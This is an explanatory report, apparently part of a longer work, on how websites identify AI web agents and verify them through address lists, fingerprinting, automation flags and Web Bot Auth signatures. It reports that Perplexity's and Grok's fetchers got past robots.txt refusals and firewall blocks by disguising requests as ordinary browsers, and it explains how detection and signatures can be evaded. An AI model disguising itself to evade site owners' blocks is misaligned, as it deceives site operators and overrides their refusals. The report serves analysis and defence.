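A small company may run its bot on a rented server whose address changes at every restart, so it may have no stable address range to publish. It may also share an outgoing address with other customers. It can rent a fixed address and set up DNS records, but that costs money and takes some skill, and few site owners will add a little-known bot to their checks. As a result, site owners can neither confirm nor disprove the bot's name, even when its requests are honest. A site that admits only verified bots will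 therefore favour large operators, although signed requests could let a small operator prove its name from any address.

Agents that run on a user's own computer are harder to check. Suppose a customer's AI agent opens the shop's price list from the customer's laptop. The request comes from the customer's home connection, and the agent's developer cannot list the home addresses of everyone who uses its software, so the check will not find the address on any list even if the agent gives its true name. If the developer offers software that runs on users' computers, the owner should not call the name forged just because the address is unlisted.

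Adding the home's network address to a list of approved addresses would not solve this. Other people in the house share the connection, and the internet provider may later give the address to another subscriber. The address identifies only the connection, so it is the same whether the customer or the agent is using the laptop.

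## Agents that present themselves as ordinary browsers

An address check runs only when a caller gives a bot's name, so undeclared agents, meaning AI agents that present themselves as ordinary browsers, avoid it. Some run on a company's servers and send a browser's name although nobody is using the browser. Others work inside a real browser on the user's own computer, so the name is true, but the request doesn't disclose that software is choosing what to click. Site owners tend to object to both, but the two kinds differ in how a site might detect them and how the law treats them.

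### Cloudflare's test of Perplexity

In the summer of 2025, some of Cloudflare's customers complained about Perplexity, a company whose AI service answers questions from web pages. They had refused its two bots in robots.txt and blocked them at the firewall, yet the service could still describe their pages. Cloudflare's *Perplexity is using stealth, undeclared crawlers to evade website no-crawl directives* (2025) describes how the company investigated:

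1. It bought several new domains, which no search engine had indexed and which nobody could find through a link.
2. It disallowed all bots in each domain's robots.txt and blocked Perplexity's two declared bots at the firewall.
3. It asked Perplexity's service questions about each domain.

Perplexity gave details of what was on web pages whose traffic Cloudflare was monitoring. Cloudflare saw requests under Perplexity's own name and, where the firewall blocked those, further requests that were labelled as Chrome on a Mac. The requests labelled as Chrome came from addresses outside Perplexity's published list and switched between networks. When Cloudflare blocked them too, Perplexity's answers became vaguer, which suggests that these requests had supplied the details.

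Cloudflare then looked for the same fingerprint in its other customers' traffic. It counted 3 to 6 million undeclared requests a day across tens of thousands of domains, compared with 20 to 25 million under Perplexity's declared name. Cloudflare removed Perplexity from its list of verified bots and gave all its customers a rule that blocks the undeclared traffic. In the same test, by contrast, ChatGPT's fetcher stopped both when robots.txt disallowed it and when Cloudflare lifted that rule but served a block page. No requests under other names followed.

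Perplexity rejected the accusation, saying that Cloudflare had wrongly attributed to it traffic from Browserbase, a company that rents out automated browsers. Perplexity said it used Browserbase only occasionally. It also argued that fetching a page to answer a person's question is not crawling.

The point about Browserbase mainly affects the estimate of volume. On the test domains, Cloudflare could connect the requests to Perplexity because it had just asked Perplexity about sites that almost nobody else knew existed. On the other domains it had only a fingerprint, which different customers of one browser service could easily share. The test is therefore good evidence that Perplexity's service obtained pages after being refused, but weaker evidence that it did so millions of times a day.

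The argument about crawling has some force against robots.txt, as it does for other user-triggered fetchers, but it is weaker here because the owners had also blocked the fetcher by name at the firewall. Cloudflare also had a commercial interest in the dispute, because it sells bot blocking and had launched a campaign a month earlier to help publishers refuse AI crawlers.

### Grok, and how common concealment is

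DataDome's *The Great Masquerade* (2025) reports a smaller test of xAI's Grok. DataDome asked Grok in its chat window to fetch one URL on a website that existed only for the test. The log recorded 16 requests, which DataDome says came from 12 network addresses, although its table lists 11. None of the requests mentioned Grok or xAI. Several were labeled as coming from Chrome on a Mac or Safari on an iPhone, and some of the addresses belonged to home internet providers.

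DataDome calls this a masquerade, which fits the requests with browser names. But seven of the requests, all sent within one second, carried the default name of a programming library, which does not identify xAI but does not disguise the requests as a person's either. DataDome also suggests that these seven were mapping the site's structure. They were all for the same page, so they could equally have been retries.

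One query on one day is weak evidence, and DataDome's article includes no reply from xAI. However, the *Fetch, Read, Reuse* experiment found the same behavior in the autumn of 2026.

Estimates of how many agents conceal themselves are poor. DataDome states that 80 per cent of AI agents do not properly identify themselves, but does not explain what "properly" means or how it counted. An agent that gives its true name but has no published address list might fail such a test, and so might one that claims to be an iPhone. A small experiment on six agents, described below, is more concrete. The browser name that each agent sent most often was Chrome, Edge or HeadlessChrome, which is Chrome running without a visible window. The name HeadlessChrome shows that software is controlling the browser, but does not identify whose software it is.

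### What an AI name costs

If sites refuse an agent under its real name, its operator has a reason to use a browser's name instead. *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web* (Chen, Chen and Karray, 2026) measures how often sites refuse agents by name. Its system, PARALLAX, requests the same page under 15 names within a minute or two, in random order, and mixes in three requests under Chrome's name. The software, network address and connection fingerprint stay the same, so any difference in treatment must come from the name or from chance. PARALLAX records a refusal only if the site served all three Chrome requests.

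In October 2026 the researchers ran the system on the 10,000 most popular domains. After they merged duplicates and dropped domains that did not reliably serve Chrome, 4,705 sites remained.

| Name in the request | Sites that refused it |
|---|---|
| Chrome (one of the three comparison requests) | 0.2% |
| Firefox | 0.5% |
| An invented research bot | 5.7% |
| Claude-User | 17.7% |
| HeadlessChrome | 18.6% |
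| ChatGPT-User | 21.2% |
| Googlebot | 21.6% |
| GPTBot | 26.2% |
| ClaudeBot | 27.8% |

Out of 1,000 sites that serve Chrome, about 212 would refuse the same client if it called itself ChatGPT-User, and 5 would refuse it as Firefox. The Firefox result shows that changing the name rarely causes a refusal by itself. Sites refused the client at least as often when it called itself Googlebot as when it called itself ChatGPT-User, so they were penalising the names of well-known bots in general, not only those of AI companies.

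The researchers were not OpenAI or Anthropic, so every AI name they used was false, and a site that refused their "ChatGPT-User" had correctly turned away an impostor. To test a real fetcher, they used Anthropic's own product to request 180 pages that sites had refused to serve to their imitation. The real fetcher received 77 per cent of them. It declined to fetch another 14 per cent because of robots.txt or a similar opt-out, and sites blocked it on only 2 per cent. The rest were errors. The real fetcher runs different software and also connects from a published address, so the comparison does not show which of these the sites relied on. It also covers only one company. Still, most of these sites would evidently serve Claude-User once they had some reason to believe the name.

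Agents that cannot prove a claim to a well-known name, including those that run on a customer's own laptop, are therefore at a disadvantage. A small developer whose bot has an unfamiliar name would probably do better, since only 5.7 per cent of sites refused the invented bot. Among the study's 482 shopping sites, though, 11.8 per cent refused it.

In *Get In, Decide, Prove*, De Valois-Franklin, Bogdan and colleagues (2026) tested merchants' sites with two automated clients that truthfully named themselves and their operator. At 105 of the 555 sites (18.9 per cent), neither client could read the home page, and among travel companies the share was 43 per cent. The count includes no matching client that used a browser's name, so some of those sites may have blocked the software itself rather than the name it gave.

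In PARALLAX, Chen and colleagues compared a simple client, which cannot run a page's scripts, with the full browser a person would use. About a tenth of the sites that served the full browser refused the simple client even when it called itself Chrome. Of the refusals the simple client met under an AI name, 61 per cent disappeared when it used Chrome's name, so a dishonest operator can gain a lot by claiming to be a browser. The other 39 per cent remained because those sites were reacting to something other than the name.

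An honest operator often can't tell in advance which sites will refuse it. Of the sites that refused the names of user-triggered fetchers, 88 per cent had not disallowed them in robots.txt, and 62 per cent of the sites that did disallow a fetcher served it anyway. Much of the decision seems to lie with intermediaries. Cloudflare and a competitor, Akamai, stood in front of 49 per cent of the sites and accounted for 75 per cent of the refusals. Sites behind Akamai refused many kinds of bot, including the invented one in 32 per cent of cases. Sites behind Cloudflare refused the invented bot in 0.9 per cent of cases but ChatGPT-User in 27 per cent, so a rule there probably targets AI names.

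DataDome drew nearly the opposite conclusion from its own test of popular sites, most of which returned a normal success code to a forged AI name. It called such a name "effectively a free pass". The two results are compatible, since 79 per cent of the sites in the PARALLAX study did not refuse ChatGPT-User either. But "free pass" suggests that the name gained access an ordinary browser would not have had. DataDome does not report what the same sites sent to an ordinary browser, so the name may have made no difference. A success code can also accompany a puzzle or a changed page, which PARALLAX checked for.

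Avoiding altered pages is a better reason than gaining access for an agent to present itself as a browser. Between 3.2 and 4.6 per cent of sites sent different content to visitors that identified themselves as AI, mostly a shorter or plainer version that other bots also received. But one major news publisher sent them a page containing a bank's sponsored text, which neither human readers nor Googlebot received. An assistant that relied on that page could present advertising to its user as news, and the user would have no way to notice. Chen and colleagues recommend that AI services also fetch pages as a browser and flag any text that appears only in the copy sent to the AI. This would protect users, but a site that notices the second request may well regard it as the kind of concealment it objects to.

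### Amazon v. Perplexity

Perplexity makes Comet, a web browser with an AI assistant that can shop for its user. The assistant takes screenshots of the page and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions about where to go next. All requests to the shop come from the user's own browser. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder?* (2026), Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that Perplexity's AI products could not use the Amazon store. Perplexity declined to add a user-agent string that would have let Amazon recognise and block the assistant.

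Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US anti-hacking law, and a similar California statute. It accused Perplexity of failing to disclose when its Comet browser was shopping for somebody and of refusing to stop when asked, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026). Amazon also objected that Comet's assistant sent customers' private data to Perplexity.

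Perplexity's main defence was that it had not entered Amazon's systems: "At bottom, the only relevant access to Amazon's servers was by users" (quoted in SiliconANGLE, 2026). It also accused Amazon of using the law to suppress a competing product, since customers see fewer of Amazon's advertisements when an assistant shops for them.

On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies while a case continues. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains that Chesney relied on the earlier case *Facebook v. Power Ventures* and found "strong evidence" of unauthorised access after Amazon had told Perplexity to stop. The order would have barred Perplexity's agents from Amazon's systems and required Perplexity to destroy the Amazon data they had collected. The Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals put the order on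 hold before it took effect.

On 4 August the Ninth Circuit cancelled the injunction. The CFAA punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation, and the court read that word to mean a person and treated the assistant as a tool. Because the user's browser communicated with Amazon and Perplexity's servers never did, the court concluded that the user, not Perplexity, had accessed Amazon's computers. It therefore found that Amazon was unlikely to win on either statute. In *Power Ventures*, by contrast, the defendant itself had caused messages to be sent through Facebook, and that court focused on whether the defendant had permission.

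The judges also worried about criminal liability, because the CFAA is a criminal statute as well as a basis for lawsuits. If using an AI assistant against a shop's wishes counted as hacking, the shop's customers might be guilty of it. Courts are supposed to resolve doubts about criminal statutes in the defendant's favour.

In its decision, the court wrote, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). It did not decide whether an agent must identify itself, or whether Perplexity might be liable under other laws, such as those on interference with property. In a footnote, the court added that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service with customers. The court was reviewing a temporary order, so the lawsuit went back to the lower court.

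On 18 August, Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider that month's decision, according to FindLaw. The court refused on 10 September, as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reported, so the decision stands.

The reasoning depends heavily on how Comet works. It may not protect an agent that runs in a browser on its developer's servers, because the developer's computers would communicate with the shop directly. It also does not settle the dispute with Cloudflare, where the pages went to a service that composes answers rather than to a browser on a customer's computer. Ropes & Gray advises developers not to treat the decision as a safe harbour.

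The company hiQ collected public profiles from LinkedIn, and the Ninth Circuit held that taking publicly available data was not access "without authorization" under the CFAA. LinkedIn then won its claim that hiQ had broken the user agreement by scraping and using fake profiles. The case ended with $500,000 in damages and a permanent injunction against hiQ.

### Whether an agent should have to announce itself

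No court has decided whether agents have a duty to identify themselves, so the arguments matter more than the outcome of one appeal. The case for a duty begins with the owner's right to set conditions for the use of its servers. Amazon had made its wishes plain, and Perplexity could easily have identified its agent in the user-agent string. A shop may also want agents to identify themselves for reasons unrelated to advertising. If an agent misreads a page and orders forty lamps, the shop has to handle the return, and it would help to know which software made the mistake. Screenshots of a customer's account may contain addresses and past orders, which a shop has some reason to care about even when the customer has agreed to share them.

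Customers are normally free to choose their tools for reading a page. They do not have to tell Amazon that they are using a price-comparison extension or that a relative is helping them at the keyboard. A shop that can recognise an assistant can also protect its revenue by refusing one that ignores advertisements, and the customer then loses a useful tool. Civil liberties groups took Perplexity's side on the statute. The Electronic Frontier Foundation told the court that Comet's users, not Perplexity, were accessing Amazon. The court wrote in its opinion that an injunction "would impair consumer choice".

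The disagreement is about whether an agent is more like a browser or a separate visitor sent by the customer. If it is like a browser, the site is dealing only with the person using it, and it's hard to see why the agent should identify itself. If it is like a separate visitor, asking it to do so seems reasonable. Comet's assistant has features of both, because it acts only at the user's request and inside the user's browser but gets its instructions from a company that the shop has not agreed to deal with. The comparison with a browser weakens as agents do more without supervision. It fits an assistant that finds a product while its user watches better than one that buys groceries every week unattended.

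The PARALLAX results complicate the case for disclosure even for someone who accepts the owner's right to refuse. If agents had a duty to announce themselves, honest ones would run into refusals that sites seldom publish, while agents that ignored the duty would keep presenting themselves as Chrome. The duty would therefore need a way to detect violations or a benefit for complying. Signed requests, the subject of the next section, would at least let sites verify the identity of an agent that announces itself.

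Amazon can forbid agents in its terms of service, but those terms bind its customers, so enforcing them would most directly target the people it wants to keep. Amazon would also still have to work out which customers are using an agent. In comments published with McCarthy's article, the law professor Eric Goldman warns that widespread contractual barriers could expose people to legal claims for everyday browsing, since few of them check whether they are allowed to visit a site. He also accepts that server operators need some power to exclude visitors, and expects no easy answer.

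### Recognising an agent that makes no claim

A site that wants to recognise undeclared agents has to study how they connect and behave. In *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026), Kang, Jeong and colleagues tested how much this reveals. They built a website with seven pages of small tasks, such as filling in a newsletter form or finding a button that appears only when the mouse passes over a panel. Six agents went through it 30 times each: the computer-use agents of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and the open-source programs AutoGen, Browser Use and Skyvern. Thirty people did the same tasks, and three conventional crawlers made 30 visits each.

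The site recorded four kinds of evidence:

- Timing covers the gaps between requests and how steady the pace is.
- Connection settings include the encryption methods that the client offers and their order, which differ between programs.
- Request headers can be missing, unusual or inconsistent. For example, most of AutoGen's requests named Edge in one header and HeadlessChrome in another.
- Behaviour on the page includes mouse movements, keystrokes, scrolling and clicks, which a script on the page reports to the site.

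The researchers trained a classifier, a program that learns to sort examples into categories, on 29 visits of each kind and then used it to label the remaining one. They repeated this until every visit had been labelled.

| Evidence | Visits labelled correctly |
|---|---|
| Timing | 85.7% |
| Connection settings | 76.7% |
| Request headers | 82.0% |
| Behaviour on the page | 100% |
| All four together | 100% |

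The last two rows leave out the crawlers, which do not run scripts and so produce no behaviour to record. The classifier also had to name the agent, which is harder than detecting a bot. Using timing, for instance, it identified ChatGPT well but often misclassified people.

The perfect scores are weak evidence of how well the classifier would work on an ordinary website. Every agent followed the same instructions on the same pages, and some of the differences came from the tasks. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Skyvern skipped the last page on every run, and only AutoGen and Browser Use clicked the hidden button. A shop has no hidden button, and its visitors arrive with different aims. All 30 people also used the researchers' laptop, so the classifier may have learned to recognise that laptop from its connection settings and headers, rather than people in general.

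ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini were almost indistinguishable by their connection settings and headers. Kang and colleagues suggest that the three may share infrastructure. A simpler explanation is that the researchers ran all three models in the same browser set-up, since the developer normally supplies the browser for models of this kind. If so, the evidence correctly identified the browser but could not show which company's model was controlling it. Cloudflare faced the same limit when it attributed a fingerprint to Perplexity.

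The classifier also takes time to identify agents. With all the evidence combined, it scored just over 60 per cent after three requests on F1, a measure that counts both missed agents and wrong labels, and its score rose with more behavioural data. That may be soon enough to interrupt a long shopping session, but a fetcher retrieving a single article will already have finished. The researchers left tests of agents that try to avoid detection to future work. They argue, plausibly, that imitating a person on every layer at once would take a lot of resources.

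Comet would be harder to detect than any agent in this test. It runs in a real browser on the customer's own computer and home connection, so its connection settings may look just like the customer's, and only behaviour would distinguish them. Mistakes in judging behaviour would also do the most harm. Most of the agents relied on the keyboard more than the mouse, and so do many people with disabilities. The study does not show how the classifier would label these people.

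When agents are rare, even a very accurate detector is wrong about many of the visits it flags. Suppose the invented shop gets 10,000 visits a day, 100 of them from undeclared agents, and its detector is right 99 per cent of the time about agents and people alike. It flags 99 agents and 99 of the 9,900 people, so half of the flagged visits are from people. If 2,000 of the visits were from agents, the same detector would flag 1,980 agents and 80 people. To interpret a flag, the shop therefore needs to know roughly how common undeclared agents are, but it doesn't have that information.

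A fingerprint is evidence but not proof. It doesn't depend on a secret, so other software can produce the same one. A browser update can also change it overnight. A later section discusses how a site should treat a visitor based on this evidence.

### The browser's automation flag

When software controls a browser, the browser may also set a flag that reports the automation to scripts on a page. Although the browser sets this flag, whoever runs the browser controls it, so the flag is a claim, like the environment variables that coding agents set. Chen and colleagues switched it off in the full browser they used for PARALLAX so that sites would not react to it while the researchers were measuring something else.

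A browser with the automation flag set is very probably under a program's control, since a person gains nothing by setting the flag and may lose access. If the flag is not set, the user could be a person or an agent whose operator has turned it off. Operators have a motive to turn it off, since almost a fifth of the sites in the PARALLAX study refused browsers that identified themselves as HeadlessChrome. The flag works best where nobody benefits from hiding automation, for instance when a shop's own developers run automated tests and want to keep them out of the sales figures.

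## Signed requests that prove which operator sent them

Whoever controls a browser can switch off its automation flag, and several customers of one cloud company may share a network address. A cryptographic signature avoids both problems because only someone with the operator's secret key can produce it. Web Bot Auth, a draft internet standard, sets out how automated clients should sign their requests and how sites should check the signatures.

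The method uses a pair of keys, two large numbers that a program generates together. The operator keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key. Software combines the private key with a piece of text to calculate a signature. Anyone can use the public key to check that the signature was made from that text with that private key, but nobody can feasibly work out the private key from the public one. The check fails if even one character of the text changes. A password would work poorly here because every site that checked it would have to know it, and a dishonest site could then use it to pose as the agent elsewhere.

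### From key pair to verified request

The current draft, *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026), comes from engineers at Cloudflare and Google. It builds on RFC 9421, an IETF standard from February 2024 for signing chosen parts of a web message. The steps are as follows:

1. The operator generates a key pair.
2. It publishes the public key in a directory, a small file at a fixed path on its own domain (`/.well-known/http-message-signatures-directory`).
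3. For each request, the agent's software writes a short text that includes the site's host name, the directory's domain, a creation time and an expiry time. It signs this text with the private key.
4. The software adds the signature to the request, along with a Signature-Agent header that names the directory's domain.
5. The receiver finds the public key in the directory, or in a copy it has kept.
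6. The receiver rebuilds the text from the request that arrived, then checks the signature and the times.

The site and the operator need no earlier contact. Suppose a small company runs a price-comparison agent from the invented domain pricebot.example. At noon UTC on 7 October 2026, the agent asks the invented shop for its price list. This example abbreviates the key identifier and the signature:

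```
GET /prices.html HTTP/1.1
Host: shop.example
User-Agent: Mozilla/5.0 Chrome/150.0.0.0
Signature-Agent: sig1="https://pricebot.example"
Signature-Input: sig1=("@authority" "@path" "signature-agent";key="sig1");
                 created=1791374400;
                 expires=1791374460;
                 keyid="q7Lm...x2Kc";
                 tag="web-bot-auth"
Signature: sig1=:Tb4z...9Dg==:
```

| Part | Meaning |
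|---|---|
| Signature-Agent | The domain whose directory holds the public key |
| "@authority" and "@path" | The signature covers the host name and the path of the page |
| "signature-agent" | The signature also covers the Signature-Agent header |
| created and expires | The signature is valid for 60 seconds (the times count seconds since the start of 1970) |
| keyid | Which key in the directory to use |
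| tag | The signature is for Web Bot Auth and not some other purpose |
| Signature | The signature itself |

From these lines, the shop rebuilds the text that the agent should have signed:

```
"@authority": shop.example
"@path": /prices.html
"signature-agent";key="sig1": "https://pricebot.example"
"@signature-params": ("@authority" "@path" "signature-agent";key="sig1");
  created=1791374400;expires=1791374460;keyid="q7Lm...x2Kc";tag="web-bot-auth"
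```

The signed text does not include the user-agent string, so the browser name is still only a claim. If the agent signed that header too, nobody could change it along the way, but the agent could still put any name there.

### What the check catches

Suppose a scanner copies pricebot's Signature-Agent header to benefit from pricebot's reputation. The scanner does not have pricebot's private key, so it has to sign with its own. The shop does not find that key in pricebot's directory, so it does not attribute the request to pricebot.

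The check also limits what someone can do with a captured copy of the real request. If they send it to a different shop, the signature no longer matches, because the rebuilt text contains that shop's host name. If they change the request to ask the same shop for a different page, it also fails, because the agent signed the path. If the copy arrives at five past twelve, the signature has expired.

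The receiver has to look up the key under the domain named in the request. If it kept every operator's keys in one collection, it might find the scanner's key there and credit the scanner's request to pricebot. Pricebot could not notice or stop this, because the receiver would never consult pricebot's directory.

Fetching the directory is itself risky, because a stranger chooses the address. Meunier and Major advise receivers to limit the file's size and how long they wait for it, and to refuse addresses inside their own network.

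As with published address lists, the check needs a third result besides verified and invalid, for when the receiver cannot tell. If the directory does not load, the receiver should keep using any copy of the key it already has. Otherwise, a brief outage at the operator would make all its agents fail the check at once. But if the directory loads and no longer lists the key, the operator has withdrawn it.

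### What a valid signature leaves open

A valid signature shows that the text was signed by someone holding the private key that matches a public key published at pricebot.example. It does not show who runs that domain or whether they are honest. Anyone can register a domain that resembles a well-known company's and sign under it, so the shop's owner still has to know which domain is really the company's.

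Anyone who steals the private key can sign requests as the operator. The draft has no way to revoke a key. The operator can only remove it from the directory and wait for receivers to replace their stored copies, which the draft's sample directory lets them keep for a day.

Someone who captures a signed request can also send it again, or replay it, until it expires. In the pricebot example, a replay can request only one page, and only for one minute. But the draft requires agents to sign only the host name, leaving the path optional, and recommends a lifetime of no more than 24 hours. If a signature covers only the host name, whoever captures it can request any page on that site until it expires. The draft's sample request has such a signature, valid for just over three hours. Encryption hides the request from most outsiders, but an intermediary or anyone who can read the server's logs might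 see it.

A receiver can prevent replays by requiring a nonce, a value that the agent uses only once, and rejecting any it has seen before. But in *Hosted Key Directories for Web Bot Auth*, Singh (2026) reports that none of the verifiers he observed did this, so his own software makes each signature expire after 60 seconds by default.

The signature does not cover the body of a request, such as the contents of an order form, unless the agent adds and signs a checksum of it. Meunier and Major left this optional because most automated requests have no body, and requiring a checksum would make agents calculate it before they could start an upload. A shop that accepts orders from signed agents should ask for the checksum.

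An operator can sign every request and still copy a site's whole catalogue or overload its server. The signature at least lets the site's owner block that operator without blocking everyone else on the same cloud. The operator could return under a new domain, but it would lose any good reputation attached to the old one.

Sometimes the signature identifies a platform but not the customer using it. Cloudflare's *The age of agents* distinguishes a crawler that works for its own operator from agents that work for end users, often through rented browsers such as Browserbase's. When Perplexity blamed Browserbase for traffic that Cloudflare had attributed to Perplexity, a signature from Browserbase would have confirmed whose browsers sent the traffic but not which customer was using them. The draft allows an agent and a rented browser to sign the same request separately, but their signatures do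 not show that the agent authorised the browser to act for it, or that any user authorised the agent.

A signature also does not show that an AI model is making the decisions. *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) points out that a scripted program can use an authenticated agent identity, just as it can use a person's account. Signed requests would therefore not have let Moltbook tell agents from people with scripts.

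The largest gap in signed requests is that signing is voluntary. *FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) tested seven browsing agents, including ChatGPT Agent and Perplexity's Comet, and found that Cloudflare's bot detection caught only one. It concludes that schemes such as Web Bot Auth are ineffective against agents that do not identify themselves. A missing signature does not count against a visitor, because ordinary browsers do not sign their requests.

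### A standard behind schedule

The IETF approved a working group for the standard on 23 October 2025, according to its *Web Bot Auth (webbotauth)*. The charter covers crawlers, web archivers, link checkers and AI agents that visit sites meant for people. It excludes authenticating the agent's user, tracking bots' reputations, and distinguishing people from bots that do not take part.

The group missed its deadlines to submit its main specifications for approval by the end of April 2026 and a document of operational advice by the end of August. According to the IETF slides *WebBotAuth Charter*, one reason is that no clear view of the work's scope emerged from the first meeting. Several participants wanted the group to agree on the problem before discussing a solution.

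On 1 September 2026 the group adopted Meunier and Major's draft as its own working document. The draft still has to pass through review and may change. This first adopted version expires on 5 March 2027 unless the group replaces it.

Changes between drafts have already made some implementations incompatible. Earlier versions put a plain web address in the Signature-Agent header, but the current one requires a label in front, such as "sig1=" in the example. In July 2026, Singh reported that at least one major verifier accepted only the old form. An agent that follows the September draft exactly could therefore fail the check at that verifier, so an operator should test its signatures against each large intermediary.

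### Directories, registries and agent cards

A site that verifies a signature from pricebot.example still knows nothing about pricebot. Guerreiro, Kirazci and Meunier (2026), in *Registry and Signature Agent card for Web bot auth*, propose that operators publish a Signature Agent Card, a file that describes the agent. It can include:

- a contact address
- the user-agent string to expect
- the name the agent looks for in robots.txt, and which of the file's rules it follows
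- whether a person triggers its requests or it crawls by itself
- the purpose of the collection and the expected number of requests

A signature can show that the claims on the card come from the operator, but not that they are true. Site owners could still compare them with the agent's conduct. If a card promises to follow "Disallow" rules and the signed requests go to disallowed pages, the operator can't blame an impostor. The card could also prevent the kind of confusion Meta caused when its assistant did not use its documented name.

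In the same proposal, a registry is a list of web addresses where sites can find these cards. Anyone can publish a registry, for instance on GitHub, and a site can choose which ones to use. A dishonest publisher could list a card for an agent it does not control, so the site still has to check the signatures.

Singh argues that many small operators will struggle even to publish a key, because they run agents from home connections or temporary cloud machines and have no stable website. He proposes that a host publish directories for them while each operator keeps its own private key. The host should give each operator a separate subdomain, because at least one widely used verifier treats all the keys in a directory as belonging to one agent, and one abusive operator could otherwise get everyone else in the directory blocked. The difficulty he describes is real, though he has an interest in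 the idea because his organisation works on such a service.

### Who signs and who checks

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) surveyed 30 deployed agents and found that only one, OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, signed its requests. Six of the 30 used browser-like names and connected from home or local networks.

Support has spread further than that count suggests. *web-bot-auth*, an explainer on a personal blog written before the April 2026 deadline, lists OpenAI's earlier browsing agent, Operator, as a signer and says Google was experimenting with signatures for Google-Agent, the name its web agents use. Cloudflare designed its version of a registry partly to collect in bulk the public keys of customers who build agents on Amazon's Bedrock AgentCore service.

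On the receiving side, the same blog lists Cloudflare, Amazon's web firewall and Vercel. Cloudflare introduced the checks for sites on its Free and Pro plans first and promised to extend them to larger customers. A site behind one of these services may benefit from signatures without installing anything, but its owner still has to decide what a verified agent is allowed to do.

A signed request can carry a browser's name without being deceptive, as ChatGPT Agent's requests show. Wang and colleagues note that many browsing agents send generic browser names because they run on Chromium, the software underlying Chrome. A site can still identify the operator by checking the signature. Meunier and Major intend signatures and browser names to be used together, because an agent may need a browser's name for pages to display properly and a signature for sites to recognise it. A site should therefore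 look for a signature before it applies any rule based on the browser's name.

No one appears to have published the share of agent traffic that is signed. The survey of 30 agents counts products rather than requests, and one popular agent could send more traffic than all the others together. An intermediary such as Cloudflare could count the signed requests it verifies, but to calculate the share it would also need to know how many requests come from undeclared agents, which nobody can measure reliably.

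### Who decides which signatures count

Critics fear that signatures will make a few companies the gatekeepers of the web. If most sites let an intermediary decide which operators to trust, an agent it rejects will lose access to much of the web at once. The market is already concentrated, since two intermediaries, Cloudflare and Akamai, accounted for most of the refusals in the PARALLAX study.

Nemethi (2025), in *Web Bot Auth, not for agents*, approves of the standard but objects that Cloudflare's version makes the company "the arbiter and on-ramp". The journalist Mathew Ingram raises a similar concern in *Does Cloudflare want to protect the web or control it?*, where he describes signed agents as part of an index that Cloudflare would verify and approve. Cloudflare reviews each application to become a verified bot. Rejected applicants have to ask customer support for the reason, because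 the dashboard does not show it. Cloudflare can also remove a bot from its global list of allowed bots for breaking the rules.

Other critics worry about the standard regardless of who runs the checks. At the working group's November 2025 meeting, according to the minutes (IETF, 2025), Daniel Gillmor said that if bots and sites kept trying to outwit each other anyway, the standard's main effect would be "a fast lane for well-resourced providers". Alissa Cooper thought commercial companies would manage and was more concerned about independent operators with few resources. She also doubted that a bot's identity was a good guide to its behaviour.

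Gillmor gave the example of Consumer Reports, an American product-testing organisation, using a bot to see the prices a shop shows to anonymous visitors. If the bot has to identify itself, the shop can show it different prices or refuse it. This objection is serious because the bot is useful only if the shop does not recognise it. Eric Rescorla wanted to protect anonymous browsing and suggested that the group concentrate on excessive traffic, which a site can limit without knowing who is responsible.

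Supporters reply that the present arrangement already favours large operators. *Use Cases for Authentication of Web Bots* (Nottingham, 2026) summarises both sides for the working group. A bot without its own addresses loses its reputation when it has to move to new ones, whereas a signature would let it keep one identity. Chen and colleagues also recommend signed requests to remedy the refusals they measured.

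A second reply is that nobody needs permission to publish a key. Anyone with a domain can set up a directory, and any site can check it directly. Cloudflare hopes that many independent curators will maintain its proposed registries, which it compares to lists of network addresses that anyone can write and share.

With open directories, no company controls who can have an identity, but critics are worried about who decides which identities to accept, and open directories don't affect that. A small operator with a valid signature may still be unknown to every registry that matters. Singh notes that although email signing is open to all, most domains that sign their email publish the keys through a handful of mail providers. He offers this as evidence that hosted keys work, but it is also a discouraging precedent, because it shows that an open standard can leave most of its users dependent on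 a few companies.

The group's promises have become weaker. The *DRAFT Charter* said the design should not introduce new "choke points" around the identity of non-browser clients. The approved IETF charter says the group will take care "to avoid architectural bottlenecks". It also says the group will address the effects on the openness of the web, but leaves this to the operational document that was due in August 2026.

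Rescorla and Barnes (2026), in *Anonymous Bot Authentication*, offer an alternative that would hide the individual bot:

1. The operator registers with an organisation called an anchor, which checks that it meets a published policy, such as being a registered company.
2. The anchor gives the bot a signed endorsement.
3. On its first visit to a site, the bot uses a zero-knowledge proof, a calculation that shows it holds a valid endorsement without revealing which one.
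4. The site, or a service working for it, issues the bot a credential that allows a limited number of requests.

The site learns that the anchor approved the bot but not which bot it is. It can limit each bot's requests and serve bots different pages than it serves people, but it cannot use the credential to single out the Consumer Reports bot, block one badly behaved bot, or audit what that bot has fetched. Rescorla and Barnes accept this limitation and say that the design has not yet had significant security analysis.

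Their system could still concentrate power in a few anchors. They write that having only a small number of anchors would be simplest for bots, and suggest that a large content delivery network might run its own. Such an anchor could not favour one approved bot over another, but it could refuse to approve a bot.

The IETF (2026) agenda for the group's July meeting gave the two proposals 40 minutes each. Meunier and Major ask sites in their draft not to draw conclusions from a missing signature, but sites can still refuse every unsigned bot. If refusal becomes common, the critics' fears will largely come true even though publishing a key remains free. But if sites use signatures mainly to admit agents they would otherwise have blocked, small operators stand to gain.

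## Proving whom an agent acts for and what it may do

In a hypothetical example, pricebot's agent signs a request to a shop to buy two lamps on Maria's account. The signature proves that the request came from pricebot, but not that Maria wants the lamps or has ever heard of pricebot. The shop must establish four things before it accepts the order, and each needs its own proof.

| Question | Proof | What can still be wrong |
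|---|---|---|
| Which operator runs the agent? | A signed request, or an address on the operator's published list | The operator may have thousands of customers |
| Which agent is it? | A key or identifier that belongs to one agent | The agent may be working for anybody |
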